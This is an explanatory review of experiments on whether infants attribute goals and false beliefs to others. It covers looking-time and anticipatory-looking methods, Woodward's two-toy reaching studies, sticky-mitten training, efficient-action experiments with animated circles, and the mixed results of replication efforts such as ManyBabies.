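# Do Infants Attribute Goals and False Beliefs to Others? The Experiments, Their Replications, and Machines That Infer Intent

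## How researchers test infants who cannot speak

Researchers who study infant social cognition ask what babies understand about other people before they can talk. When an infant watches a woman reach for a cup and pick it up, does the infant see only a movement that ends at the cup, or does it understand that she wants the cup? A harder question is whether infants understand false beliefs. Suppose someone moves the cup to another shelf while the woman is out of the room. An adult expects her to come back and look on the old shelf, because she still thinks the cup is there. Since the 1990s, psychologists have reported that infants attribute goals to others within their first year and, more surprisingly, false beliefs within their second. Other laboratories have repeated some of these experiments, with mixed results.

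Researchers in this field use a few ordinary words in fixed senses. An agent is anything an observer treats as acting by itself toward goals, such as a person, a dog, a puppet or a triangle moving across a screen. A goal is the object or outcome an action is aimed at. An intention is a goal plus a plan for reaching it, so two people who both want a cup of tea may have different intentions, such as boiling the kettle or asking a friend to do it. Epistemic states include what an agent knows, believes, perceives and is ignorant of. Someone who knows that the cup is on the shelf is right about it and has good grounds, such as having put it there. A belief is anything someone takes to be true, whether or not it is.

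The ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states is called theory of mind, after a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed the solution. Three philosophers who commented on the article, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, pointed out that this could not show whether Sarah had a theory of mind, because she might simply have known how to get bananas, without considering what the man thought.

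A true belief matches the facts, so it is hard to test whether an observer is reasoning about the belief or only about the facts. Suppose a hungry man saw bananas go into a red box, and they are still there. An observer who reasons about his belief will expect him to go to the red box, but so will an observer who reasons only that hungry people go where the bananas are. If the man doesn't know where the bananas are, the two observers are still hard to tell apart, because nobody can say where he will look. They make clearly different predictions only when he believes something false. Harman sketched a test that uses a false belief. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into a pot. The experimenter moves the banana to a second pot while the other chimpanzee isn't looking, then checks which pot the first chimpanzee expects the other to reach into.

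Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a story for children in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. None of those between three and four pointed to the blue cupboard in both versions of the story, but 57% of those between four and six did, and 86% of those between six and nine. Children passed simpler versions at somewhat younger ages. When Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies in their *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001), children of two and a half answered wrongly more than 80% of the time, children of three years and eight months were right about half the time, and older children did better than chance. For two decades, the standard view was that children come to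 understand false belief at around four.

The infant studies challenge that date. Besides understanding belief, a child doing the spoken task has to follow a story, understand the question and resist pointing to where the chocolate really is. A younger child might fail at any of these. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a test without words and reported that 15-month-olds respond to an agent's false belief.

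### Three methods

Habituation is the oldest method for testing infants without words. An infant sits on a parent's lap or in a car seat and watches the same event repeatedly on a stage or screen. An observer who cannot see the event times how long the infant looks. In many laboratories, a trial ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds in a row, and researchers stop repeating the event when looking time has fallen to a set level, often half of what it was at the start. They then change something about the event. If the infant looks longer again, the infant has noticed the change.

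That shows only that the infant can tell two things apart. The violation-of-expectation method also tests what the infant expects, by comparing an event that looks new with one that should not happen. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the experiment that established the method, which tested expectations about objects rather than agents. In 1985, Baillargeon and two colleagues habituated infants of five and a half months to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then stood a box in its path. In one test event, the screen stopped against the hidden box at 120 degrees, a movement the infants had not seen before. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as it had during habituation, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, but not when the box stood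 out of the screen's path. Baillargeon concluded that they expected the box to go on existing behind the screen and to block it. Studies of goals and beliefs use the same design, but the unexpected event is an agent's action.

Anticipatory-looking studies measure what an infant expects before the agent acts. An eye tracker records, many times a second, where on the screen the infant is looking. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) showed infants an animated fish that swam under a round cover and came out heading for one of two toys, a duck or a turtle. A glance across the cover to one side counted as a prediction if it came before the fish reappeared or within 200 milliseconds afterward, since a later glance could be a reaction to seeing the fish. Other studies freeze the video at the critical moment and score only the infant's first look. In a 2025 replication,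 *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, 29 of 50 infants of about nine months looked first at the actress predicted by the hypothesis. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Daum and colleagues tested whether looking time and predictive glances agree. They adapted an experiment by Amanda Woodward in which a hand reaches for one of two toys, using a fish instead of a hand. After eight trials in which the fish always went to the same toy, such as a duck, they swapped the toys' positions. Judged by looking time, nine-month-olds expected the fish to follow the duck to its new place. Their predictive glances did not show this expectation and, if anything, went to the old place. In a second experiment, the two measures agreed only after the third birthday. Margoni and colleagues suggest that an infant may expect an outcome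 without looking ahead to it, just as an adult may know what a partner is about to do and simply wait. That is plausible, though it also makes a failure to look ahead hard to interpret.

The third method is choice by reaching. The infant watches two characters behave differently, and then someone who does not know which character did what holds both out at equal distance. The first one the infant touches counts as its choice. Researchers swap sides and roles across infants so that a liking for the left hand or for yellow cancels out. They then count how many infants chose each character. If 13 of 16 infants choose the same one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 times in 100. For 12 of 16, the figure is nearly 8 in 100, which most journals would not accept as evidence of an effect. A choice shows which character the infant prefers, but not why, or what the infant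 expects either character to do.

### A worked example

An invented experiment shows what counts as an effect in looking time. A puppet repeatedly walks past a bell to reach a drum. One infant looks for 14, 12 and 10 seconds on the first three trials, an average of 12, and then for 9, 7, 6 and 5. The last three trials average 6 seconds, half the starting level, so the habituation phase ends. The experimenter then swaps the bell and the drum. On some test trials the puppet takes a new path to the drum, and on others it takes its old path, which now ends at the bell.

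Sixteen infants tested this way look for an average of 9.0 seconds when the puppet goes to the bell and 6.5 seconds when it goes to the drum. How much the 2.5-second difference means depends on how much it varies between infants. Suppose the infants' individual differences have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, so that several infants show the opposite pattern. The standard error of the average difference is then 4 divided by the square root of 16, or 1 second. The observed difference is 2.5 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between 2 and 3 times in 100, which is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100 for counting a result as an effect.

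The bell may just be more fun to look at, so this result is not yet evidence about goals. A second group of sixteen infants therefore sees the same test events, but in their earlier trials only the drum was on the stage, so the puppet had nothing to choose between. These infants look for 7.8 and 7.5 seconds, a difference of 0.3. The claim depends on the gap between the two groups' differences, which is 2.2 seconds, and finding an effect in one group and none in the other is not enough to support it. If both groups' scores have the same spread, the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 seconds, so the gap could easily be chance. The experiment would need about 27 infants in each group for a gap of this size to reach statistical significance, and many infant studies have had fewer.

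### The dispute over looking time

Stahl and Kibbe (2022), who defend the violation-of-expectation method, say thousands of studies have used it. Its critics have never accepted longer looking as evidence of what an infant thinks. An infant may look longer at something because it is new, bright, lopsided or moves a lot, or because it is familiar and the infant has not finished taking it in. This last possibility complicates the drawbridge study, where the "impossible" event was also the familiar one. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. Infants of six and a half months preferred the new one by 15 seconds. Because the preference depends on age and exposure, a researcher who does not know which preference to expect from an infant can interpret either result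 as a success.

Marshall Haith argued in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?* (1998) that researchers should control for every perceptual explanation before they propose a cognitive one. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (2022), Paulus argues that it should not. He accepts that looking time can show that infants tell two stimuli apart, but he rejects the inferences from longer looking to surprise and from surprise to a particular piece of knowledge. People also stare out of fear or desire, and they can be surprised for many reasons. He points to a model by Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen that reproduced the drawbridge results using only rising and falling activation, without any concept of an object. He also questions the method's validity, arguing that we measure intelligence because we see people behave intelligently, but nobody sees babies act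 on other people's false beliefs. Older children have also sometimes failed more direct tests of abilities that researchers credit to infants based on looking times.

The defence rests mainly on control conditions. Margoni and colleagues agree that longer looking in one condition is never enough evidence by itself. They ask for a second condition that keeps the suspect feature but removes the violation, and for a significant difference between the two. In one study, infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed up than when the hand kept hold of it. No earlier trials had made either event familiar. In another study, infants looked longer when a tall rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in its high window than when a short rabbit did. Infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one at each side of the screen, did not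 look longer. Presumably the second rabbit allowed them to explain why none had appeared in the window, and it is hard to see how a preference for novelty would produce the same pattern.

Results like these count against the simplest versions of the perceptual account. Defenders of looking time are less convincing when they explain failed experiments. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants who have an expectation might still not show it: the events run too fast, there are too many trials, the props are odd, or the infant is tired or ill at ease. They also offer what they call tentative explanations for the few experiments in which infants looked longer at the *expected* event. Each reason is sensible, and they support several with experiments, but a researcher who can pick from such a list after seeing the data can rescue almost any hypothesis. Paulus has a related worry that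 if defenders can dismiss every failure on other kinds of tests by calling those tests too demanding, nobody could ever prove that looking time is the more sensitive measure. Eye tracking, the remedy he prefers, has problems too, as the fish showed.

Small samples make all of this worse. Infants cry, fall asleep and get distracted, so researchers often have to exclude some of them. Daum and colleagues kept 24 infants in their first experiment and excluded 19, 16 of them for fussiness. The saliva-sharing replication lost 12 of 62. When a quarter or more of the sample can drop out, it matters a good deal who decides which infants to exclude, and when. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the methods and analyses before anyone collects data, so the exclusion rules are fixed in advance and the result is published whether or not it supports the hypothesis.

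An ordinary significance test also cannot distinguish an absent effect from one that the study was too small to detect. A Bayes factor can help. It is the ratio of how probable the data are under one statistical model, such as one with an effect, to how probable they are under another, such as one without. A ratio of 10 favours the first model, a ratio of one tenth favours the second, and a ratio near 1 means that the data barely favour one over the other. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test a famous claim that infants pick up abstract patterns in strings of syllables. With 839 infants from 30 laboratories, it found no difference in looking time between strings that kept the pattern and strings that broke it, and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was no difference.

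That project belongs to ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant study in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger samples did not solve most of the field's problems, as the consortium's leaders had hoped they would. Infants' preference for the sing-song way adults talk to babies replicated well. Several later projects found no effect or the opposite effect, including ManyBabies 2, which compared where toddlers look before a knowledgeable agent acts and before an ignorant one does. Testing more infants makes an average more precise, but it does not make any one infant's score more repeatable or show whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

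*ManyBabies 5* addresses part of that last problem. It tests a model that Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames proposed in the 1980s, which researchers have used ever since to explain why infants sometimes prefer the familiar and sometimes the new. In a plan submitted for review in January 2023, the team predicts that the preference for novelty will grow with longer exposure, with age and with simpler pictures. They planned to show at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old computer-made figures and fractals, each in a simple and a complex form, and then test whether the infants preferred to look at the picture they had just seen or a new one. The study includes no agents or impossible events, so it cannot show whether infants have expectations about goals or beliefs, but it could show how long an infant of a given age has to look before familiarity stops being a rival explanation. The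 team meant to finish collecting data by mid-2024. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* project page gives August 2026 as the end date for the university's own part. In June 2026, McMillan and colleagues described the study as still under way, and no results have appeared since.

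## A hand reaches for one of two toys

Most claims about infants' understanding of goals go back to an experiment Amanda Woodward reported in 1998. An infant sits facing a small stage with two toys, such as a teddy bear on the left and a ball on the right. A hand reaches in and grasps the bear. This reach is repeated until the infant habituates, and then the toys change places. In one test event the hand reaches left, as before, and grasps the ball, and in the other it reaches right and grasps the bear. Infants looked longer when the hand grasped the ball.

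During habituation, the hand always goes left and always goes to the bear, so nobody can tell which of these the infant has noticed. After the toys are swapped, the hand must move in a new direction to reach the bear, and the old movement takes it to the ball. An infant who remembered only where the hand went should look longer at the reach to the bear. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds instead looked longer at the reach to the ball, and five-month-olds did so more weakly. Woodward concluded that the infants took the original reach to be aimed at the bear and expected later reaches to go to the bear too. Psychologists call this goal attribution.

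Woodward tested whether a hand simply draws an infant's eye to whatever it touches, so that the infant notices when it touches something else. When a rod about the size of an arm replaced the hand, nine-month-olds who had seen it touch one toy did not look longer when it touched the other. Six-month-olds responded the same way to a mechanical device with fingers that closed around a toy. In a study published a year later, Woodward let a hand fall limply onto the toy, back first, and infants of five and nine months also did not look longer when the hand touched the other toy.

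So contact with a toy doesn't fully explain the effect. But rods and limp hands are also less familiar to babies than grasping hands, and an unfamiliar event may make it harder for them to take in the rest of the scene. When Guajardo and Woodward, in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, put a glove on the hand, the effect disappeared at both 7 and 12 months. An adult who sees a gloved hand pick up a bear has no doubt that somebody wants it. Perhaps the infants didn't recognise the glove as part of a person, but if so, the result depends a good deal on the look of a bare hand.

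### How large the effect is

Elizabet Spaepen and Elizabeth Spelke repeated the experiment with a toy truck and a doll. In *Will any doll do?* (2007), 16 infants of about 12 months watched a woman reach for one toy, then watched six test trials in which she alternated between the two. The infants looked longer when she reached for the toy she had not chosen at first, mostly on the first pair of test trials. The average difference in looking time was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across infants, which is very large for a study of babies.

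The typical effect is much smaller. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 looking-time studies of expectations about agents or objects, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event, or 0.29 standard deviations. If infants' looking times at the expected and unexpected events correlate at about 0.5, a study needs about 95 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Most of the reaching experiments had 16 to 30 infants per group. One test for publication bias suggested that imprecise studies with small or negative effects were missing from the literature, but another found no sign of bias.

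Kunin and colleagues also found some support for the method. Infants looked longer both at unexpected events and at events that were visually new but not surprising, and the two effects were about the same size. But studies that habituated infants fully, instead of showing a fixed number of trials, found a larger effect only for visual change. If unexpected events were just another kind of visual change, full habituation should have increased both effects.

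*The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of one of Woodward's experiments with 30 nine-month-olds, and its result complicates her interpretation. Woodward's infants saw two kinds of test event, but these infants saw all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new path. How long they looked depended mainly on the path, and they favoured the old one whichever toy the hand grasped. In Woodward's version, the new toy always lies on the old path, so a preference for that path would produce her result even if infants did not attribute goals to the hand. The rod followed the same paths and produced no effect, so this preference would have to be specific to hands. Because pupils widen when people process something demanding, the team also gave the infants' pupil measurements to seven groups of analysts. Two groups found nothing significant, and the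 other five disagreed about the pattern.

### What infants take the goal to be

Even if infants see the reach as aimed at a goal, they could take that goal to be this particular bear, any bear or any soft toy. Spaepen and Spelke tested this by replacing both toys out of sight after habituation. An infant who had watched the woman reach for a red tow truck beside a white male doll now saw an orange dump truck and a black female doll. An infant who thought she wanted only the red truck would have no reason to expect one reach over the other. The 16 infants looked longer when she reached for the doll, as if they took her goal to be any truck.

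Other infants of the same age could tell the trucks apart. After looking at two identical trucks for 30 seconds, they preferred to look at a different one, and the same was true of the dolls. But when the woman repeatedly chose one of two trucks, or one of two dolls, 20 infants looked about equally at later reaches for either. In two more experiments with 16 infants each, the toys slid to their new places in full view to make them easier to follow, and the infants still showed no preference.

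An adult who saw someone pass over the same tow truck several times would conclude that she wanted the dump truck. Twelve-month-olds seem to have expected only that she wanted a truck. It is unclear how broad this category is, because trucks and dolls differ in many ways, including whether they have faces. A small effect might also not show up in a group of 16. But the results count against a simple preference for the old path, because one of the two test reaches in the two-truck experiment also followed that path, and infants didn't look longer at it.

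The original display is also ambiguous because a woman who always picks the bear may like bears or may be avoiding the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers had usually assumed the first explanation without testing it. They studied approach and avoidance separately and concluded that infants represent approach more readily. That fits the usual interpretation, but it also suggests that infants' idea of a goal is narrower than an adult's, which includes avoiding things.

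Infants seem to attach the goal to a particular person. In work that Sirois and colleagues review, infants who had seen one person reach for a toy did not expect a second person to want it too. If they had only linked hands with that toy, they should have expected the second person to reach for it as well.

#### When there was nothing to choose between

The effect usually disappears if only one toy is on the stage during habituation and the second is added for the test. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported this in 2005 with infants of five and a half months, who watched a box that moved by itself. One explanation is that infants infer what the agent prefers. Going to the only toy shows no preference, so when a second toy appears, the infant cannot predict which one the agent will choose.

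A 2009 study by Luo and Susan Johnson supports this reading. Six-month-olds could see two toys, but a screen hid one of them from the person reaching. When both toys later became visible to her, the infants did not expect her to keep reaching for the same one. The infants had seen both toys throughout, so the result depends on what the person could see, and an association between her hand and the toy wouldn't explain it.

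Mikołaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate proposed a different explanation in 2012. They found that nine-month-olds did attribute a goal when there was only one object, provided that the agent made efficient detours around obstacles to reach it. On their account, infants need some evidence that the agent is trying to reach the object, but they do not need to know what the agent prefers. The agent can provide that evidence by choosing the object over another or by changing course to reach it. A straight approach to the only object in view provides neither kind of evidence. This account explains both results, whereas the preference account does not easily explain the detour result.

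#### Unwilling and unable

Tanya Behne and three colleagues objected in 2005 that studies like Woodward's may show only that infants can tell two scenes apart. They compared infants' reactions to actions with the same outcome but different intentions. An adult passed toys to an infant across a table but sometimes failed to hand one over. On some trials she was unwilling and teasingly held the toy back, and on others she was unable, for instance because she kept dropping it. From nine months, infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more often. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

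An advantage of this evidence is that it doesn't depend on interpreting how long infants look. It also includes failed attempts, which the two-toy experiment leaves out because the hand always succeeds. An infant who only linked actions with their results would react the same way to teasing and dropping. However, the adult's movements inevitably differed a little between the two, and babies have plenty of chances to learn what teasing looks like before they are nine months old.

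### Velcro mittens and infants too young to reach

Most infants start to reach for and grasp things between four and six months, about the age at which they first show Woodward's effect. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham suspected that the two were connected. In 2005 they gave three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro and let them play for 200 seconds with a bear and a ball that stuck to the mittens. Half of the infants played before the two-toy experiment and half afterwards. Those who had already played looked longer when the actor reached for the new toy. The others looked for equally long at both reaches, as untrained three-month-olds usually do. The experimenters argued that infants come to see other people's reaches as aimed at objects by getting hold of objects themselves.

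Sarah Gerson and Woodward found the same effect in two further studies, with groups of 24 and 30 infants. Infants who only watched someone else handle the toys did not show it. What infants learned from using the mittens was surprisingly narrow, though, because the effect disappeared when the test used different toys from the ones they had played with.

*The sticky mittens paradigm* (Van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 studies and found that the training fairly consistently changed how infants saw other people's actions, but didn't reliably improve their own reaching. Of five studies with independent data on reaching and grasping, two found an immediate gain, one found a delayed gain on a different measure, and two found none. This makes it harder to attribute the change in looking to motor skill. A toy that sticks to a mitten also shows infants that touching a thing makes it move,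 and perhaps learning this is what changes their looking.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) argues that three-month-olds already understand that reaches have goals, but don't know that people usually reach for objects rather than places. In Woodward's display, the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place before the test. An infant who considers the toy and the place equally likely goals should look equally at both test events, because each changes one and keeps the other.

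Their experiments changed what infants saw during habituation. The toys also changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched one, to show that the reach had an effect.

| What stayed the same during habituation | Infants | Looking when the toy changed | Looking when the place changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy and place | 20 | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Toy only | 24 | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
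| Place only | 24 | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Place only, with new arm movements at test | 24 | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| Toy only, but the arm fell limply | 24 | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

Without any practice, infants expected the actor to keep reaching for the same toy if he had reached for it in different places. If he had reached for different toys in one place, they expected him to return to that place. The standardised effects in the three experiments that found a difference were 0.39, 0.53 and 0.35. In the two experiments that tested place, infants looked longer when the hand went somewhere new, the opposite of what a general preference for the old path would produce.

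Infants might instead notice whatever stays the same while other things vary, and look longer when it changes. That would explain the first four rows of the table without infants needing any notion of a goal. The experiment with the limp arm is important because it tests this explanation. The toy stayed the same, as in the second row, but the actor looked away and his arm dropped so that the back of his hand landed on the toy. Infants who only tracked regularities should have looked longer when the arm landed on the other toy, but they didn't.

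These results call for some caution because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the limp arm and the deliberate reach 3.4% of the time. For the difference between the first two rows, the figure is 4.9%. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls, with a different actor and setting. The limp-arm display also changed the actor's gaze, hand posture and arm movement at the same time, so it can't show which of these infants rely on. Woo and colleagues did register their methods and analyses in advance.

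Liu and Almeida (2023) took up the same dispute in *Knowing before doing*, using data from eight earlier papers on 650 infants too young to reach. They asked which features of an experiment best predicted longer looking at the unexpected event. Mitten training was a weaker predictor than whether the action visibly changed something on contact and whether the display made the goal unambiguous.

Using a Bayesian model of the two-toy experiments, Liu and Almeida estimated that an unambiguous goal added 3.4 seconds to infants' preference for the unexpected event (90% interval 0.6 to 6.5) and that mitten training added 1.0 second (−1.0 to 3.1). Both intervals included zero in a more elaborate model that let conditions from the same paper resemble one another in more ways. Liu and Almeida preferred the simpler model because it fitted the data much better.

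The pooled analysis supports this point less strongly than its sample of 650 infants would suggest. Only three of the 18 two-toy conditions had an unambiguous goal. Those three included 60 infants, 48 of them from the experiments by Woo, Liu and Spelke, so the analysis can't serve as an independent check on those experiments. It also doesn't include the original mitten study. A fair test would give mittens to one group of infants and show unambiguous reaches to another, in the same laboratory and with the same toys. It would need many more infants than either side has used so far.

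Both sides may be partly right. In *Exploring infant action processing*, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) note that the mittens may work through the causal or statistical information infants gain from acting, rather than through the movement itself. Practice does seem to help older infants. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), Chung, Filippi and Woodward gave 80 nine-month-olds both tool-use training and a test in which they could imitate an adult's goal. Infants who trained first did better on the test, especially if they had started with weak skills at using one action to make another possible. Infants could use their own experience in this way at nine months and still have begun with some idea of a goal at three months.

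### Looking to the toy before the hand arrives

Woodward's measure starts once the hand has reached a toy. In 2012, Erin Cannon and Woodward tested whether 11-month-olds look at the toy a hand will grasp before the hand gets there. The infants saw a hand grasp one of two toys. The toys then changed places, and the hand began to reach but stopped before getting to either one. The infants looked towards the toy it had grasped earlier, in its new position, which suggested that they predicted the action from its goal.

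In 2019, Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues could not reproduce Cannon and Woodward's finding that infants look ahead towards the old toy. Across experiments in more than one laboratory, including a direct repeat of the original, infants looked ahead along the old path instead. The predictive glances in Daum and colleagues' fish study had not followed the toy either. For now, the evidence that infants of about a year predict a reach from its goal is weaker than the evidence that they notice afterwards when the goal has changed.

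Timing may account for some of this. To look ahead, an infant has to recall the goal, find the toy in its new place and look there, all within a second or so. Even for simpler actions, the age at which infants are reported to look ahead varies widely. *Looking Ahead*, a 2013 study of infants' gaze and motor skill, notes that in some experiments 10- and 12-month-olds looked ahead to where a hand would put an object but six-month-olds did not, while in others six-month-olds did too. The study attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what infants can do with their own hands.

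Successful predictions wouldn't settle whether infants attribute goals, either. Sirois and colleagues cite a computer model by Christian Gumbsch and others that learned from the statistics of observed events to direct its gaze to the targets of actions, without a built-in mechanism for anticipating goals. Applin and Kibbe (2019) found that infants can look ahead to the hiding place of the toy an agent wants without remembering what the toy looks like. When the experimenters revealed the hidden object, the infants did not seem to notice whether it was the right one.

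## A ball takes the short way to its goal

Woodward's experiments test which object infants think a reach is aimed at, but not what path they expect an agent to take. Adults expect someone who wants a cup to walk straight to it, or around a table if one is in the way. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether 12-month-olds expect something similar. The infants watched animated circles, so nothing on the screen had a face or hands.

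The infants saw a small circle and a large circle with an upright rectangle between them. The small circle jumped over the rectangle and came to rest against the large one. Once the infants had habituated to this, the experimenters took the rectangle away. In one test event, the small circle jumped as before. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump.

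The infants looked longer at the jump even though they had already seen it many times and had never seen the straight path, so a preference for novelty can't explain the result. A control group saw the same jumps during habituation, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) report in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* that these infants looked about equally long at the two test events. Both groups saw the same movements and the same tests, so the difference must come from where the rectangle had stood, not from jumps being more interesting to watch. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that the first group took the jump as a way past an obstacle and expected the circle to stop jumping once the way was clear. The control group had never seen the jump serve a purpose, so they had no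 basis for a prediction.

### Action, goal and constraint

The "intentional stance" in the title is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, objected that the experiment showed only that the infants had attributed a goal to the circle. They argued that any creature that can pursue a goal adjusts its movements when an obstacle disappears, which they called motor competence, and that the result could be explained without rationality or belief. They also pointed out that if infants attribute intentions only to rational agents, then for an infant no agent can act irrationally.

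Two of the original experimenters, Csibra and Gergely (1998), proposed a simpler account of their own in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They suggested that infants take a "teleological stance", which relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation through the principle of rational action. By this principle, an infant accepts a goal as the explanation of an action only if the action looks like the best way to reach that goal given the constraints. In the circle experiment, the best way is the shortest path that isn't blocked.

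The principle links action, goal and constraints, so an infant who knows two of them can work out the third. The 1995 experiment tests whether infants can infer the action from the goal and the constraints. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, repeated it with a ball that flew in from beyond the edge of the screen, so that infants couldn't tell whether it had started moving by itself. The ball flew just high enough to clear an obstacle and landed against a target, and the obstacle's height changed from trial to trial. When the obstacle was gone, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the old arc than at a straight approach. Biro and colleagues later got the same result from 42 twelve-month-olds even when another ball visibly knocked the first one into motion, though they had no comparison group that saw the obstacle out of the ball's way.

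In the second inference, the infant uses the action and the constraints to infer a goal that the infant never sees. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, showed infants a film of a large circle following a small one. The small circle went through a gap too narrow for the large one, which went around, and the film stopped before the chase ended. When shown possible endings, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large circle did not catch the small one. Wagner and Carey (2005) repeated the experiment with some changes in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* and found support for this inference.

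Csibra and his colleagues tested the third inference, from the action and the goal to a constraint, by hiding the area under the circle's jump behind a screen. When they removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if nothing was there, as if the jump had led them to expect an obstacle. Nine-month-olds failed both of the 2003 tests, although infants of that age had passed the 1999 one. Predicting an action from things in view seems easier than working backwards from an action to something unseen.

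None of these inferences requires the infant to think about what the circle wants or believes. Csibra and Gergely illustrated this with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. An infant can use the first kind of explanation by comparing the chicken's path with the real road. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that infants were also attributing desires, but they thought the simpler ability came first.

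Their account also implies that an observer who considers only the actual constraints can't make sense of some actions based on false beliefs. If someone walks around a wall that she wrongly believes is there, the actual constraints don't justify her detour. Csibra and Gergely suggested that children overcome this limit by replacing the real constraints with imagined ones and treating those as the agent's beliefs. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) develops the same idea, arguing that children keep using the same principle of rational action when they begin to reason about minds.

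### When the agent has been wasting effort

The early experiments did not show how general the infants' expectation was. The infants might have had a simple rule that things go straight when nothing is in the way. They might also have learned, while watching, that this particular circle was efficient or always jumped just high enough to clear the obstacle. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tried to separate these possibilities in three experiments with 20 six-month-olds each.

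In the first, a red ball with eyes and a smile set off towards a blue cone, but a barrier dropped in front of it. The ball backed up and jumped over the barrier. The barriers varied in height, and the ball jumped higher over the taller ones. For the test, Liu and Spelke used a barrier only a third as high as the lowest one the infants had seen. The ball cleared it either with a low jump that was new to the infants or with the highest of the familiar jumps. Infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. Since both jumps were curved, a rule about straight lines would not explain the difference.

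In the second experiment, every barrier fell beyond the cone, so all the jumps were pointless. Infants looked for 11.2 seconds at high jumps and 12.8 at low ones, not a reliable difference. The third experiment began with the same pointless jumps, but in the test a low barrier fell in the ball's path for the first time. Infants now looked for 12.5 seconds at the high jump and 10.2 at the low one. They seemed to expect the ball to move efficiently, even though it had not done so before. The 1995 control group had made no such prediction, perhaps because those infants never saw the circle face an obstacle.

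If that is right, infants start out assuming that agents save effort and drop the assumption only for the situation in which an agent has wasted it. This also partly answers the Premacks, who had asked whether an infant would attribute a goal to a ball that jumps higher than it needs to. But the statistical support is weaker than the pattern suggests. The third experiment is convincing only if its result differs from that of the second, which had the same habituation phase and the same two jumps. Based on the estimates Liu and Spelke report, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than 1 time in 10. The gap between the first two experiments was significant, but not after they excluded one unusually influential infant.

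It is also unclear what infants expect an agent to minimize. In these films the high jump was longer, more curved and faster than the low one, and Liu and Spelke note that infants may have considered only the length or directness of the path, with no idea of physical or mental effort. Testing whether infants weigh the difficulty of an action against how much the agent wants the goal requires a different kind of experiment.

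### Infants who cannot yet reach

Six-month-olds could have learned about efficient movement from their own reaching. But they have never jumped over an obstacle, and Woo and colleagues cite such experiments as evidence that infants understand actions they have never performed. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach, provide a more direct test.

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, combined the barrier test with the Velcro mittens described earlier. They trained 20 three-month-olds with the mittens for three minutes, gave another 20 mittens without Velcro, and gave a third group of 20 no training. All the infants then watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was gone, only the infants who had picked up toys with the Velcro mittens looked longer at the old, arched reach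 than at a new, direct one. The researchers repeated the Velcro training with 52 more infants and moved the barrier to the far side of the ball for half of them. The half who saw the barrier on the far side showed no preference, while the others again looked longer at the arched reach.

The table had no barriers on it during training, so the infants could hardly have learned there that people reach around obstacles. Skerry and colleagues think that the training helped the infants see what the reach was for, and that they then applied an expectation of efficiency they already had. It is unclear where that expectation came from, since three months of watching other people might be enough to learn it.

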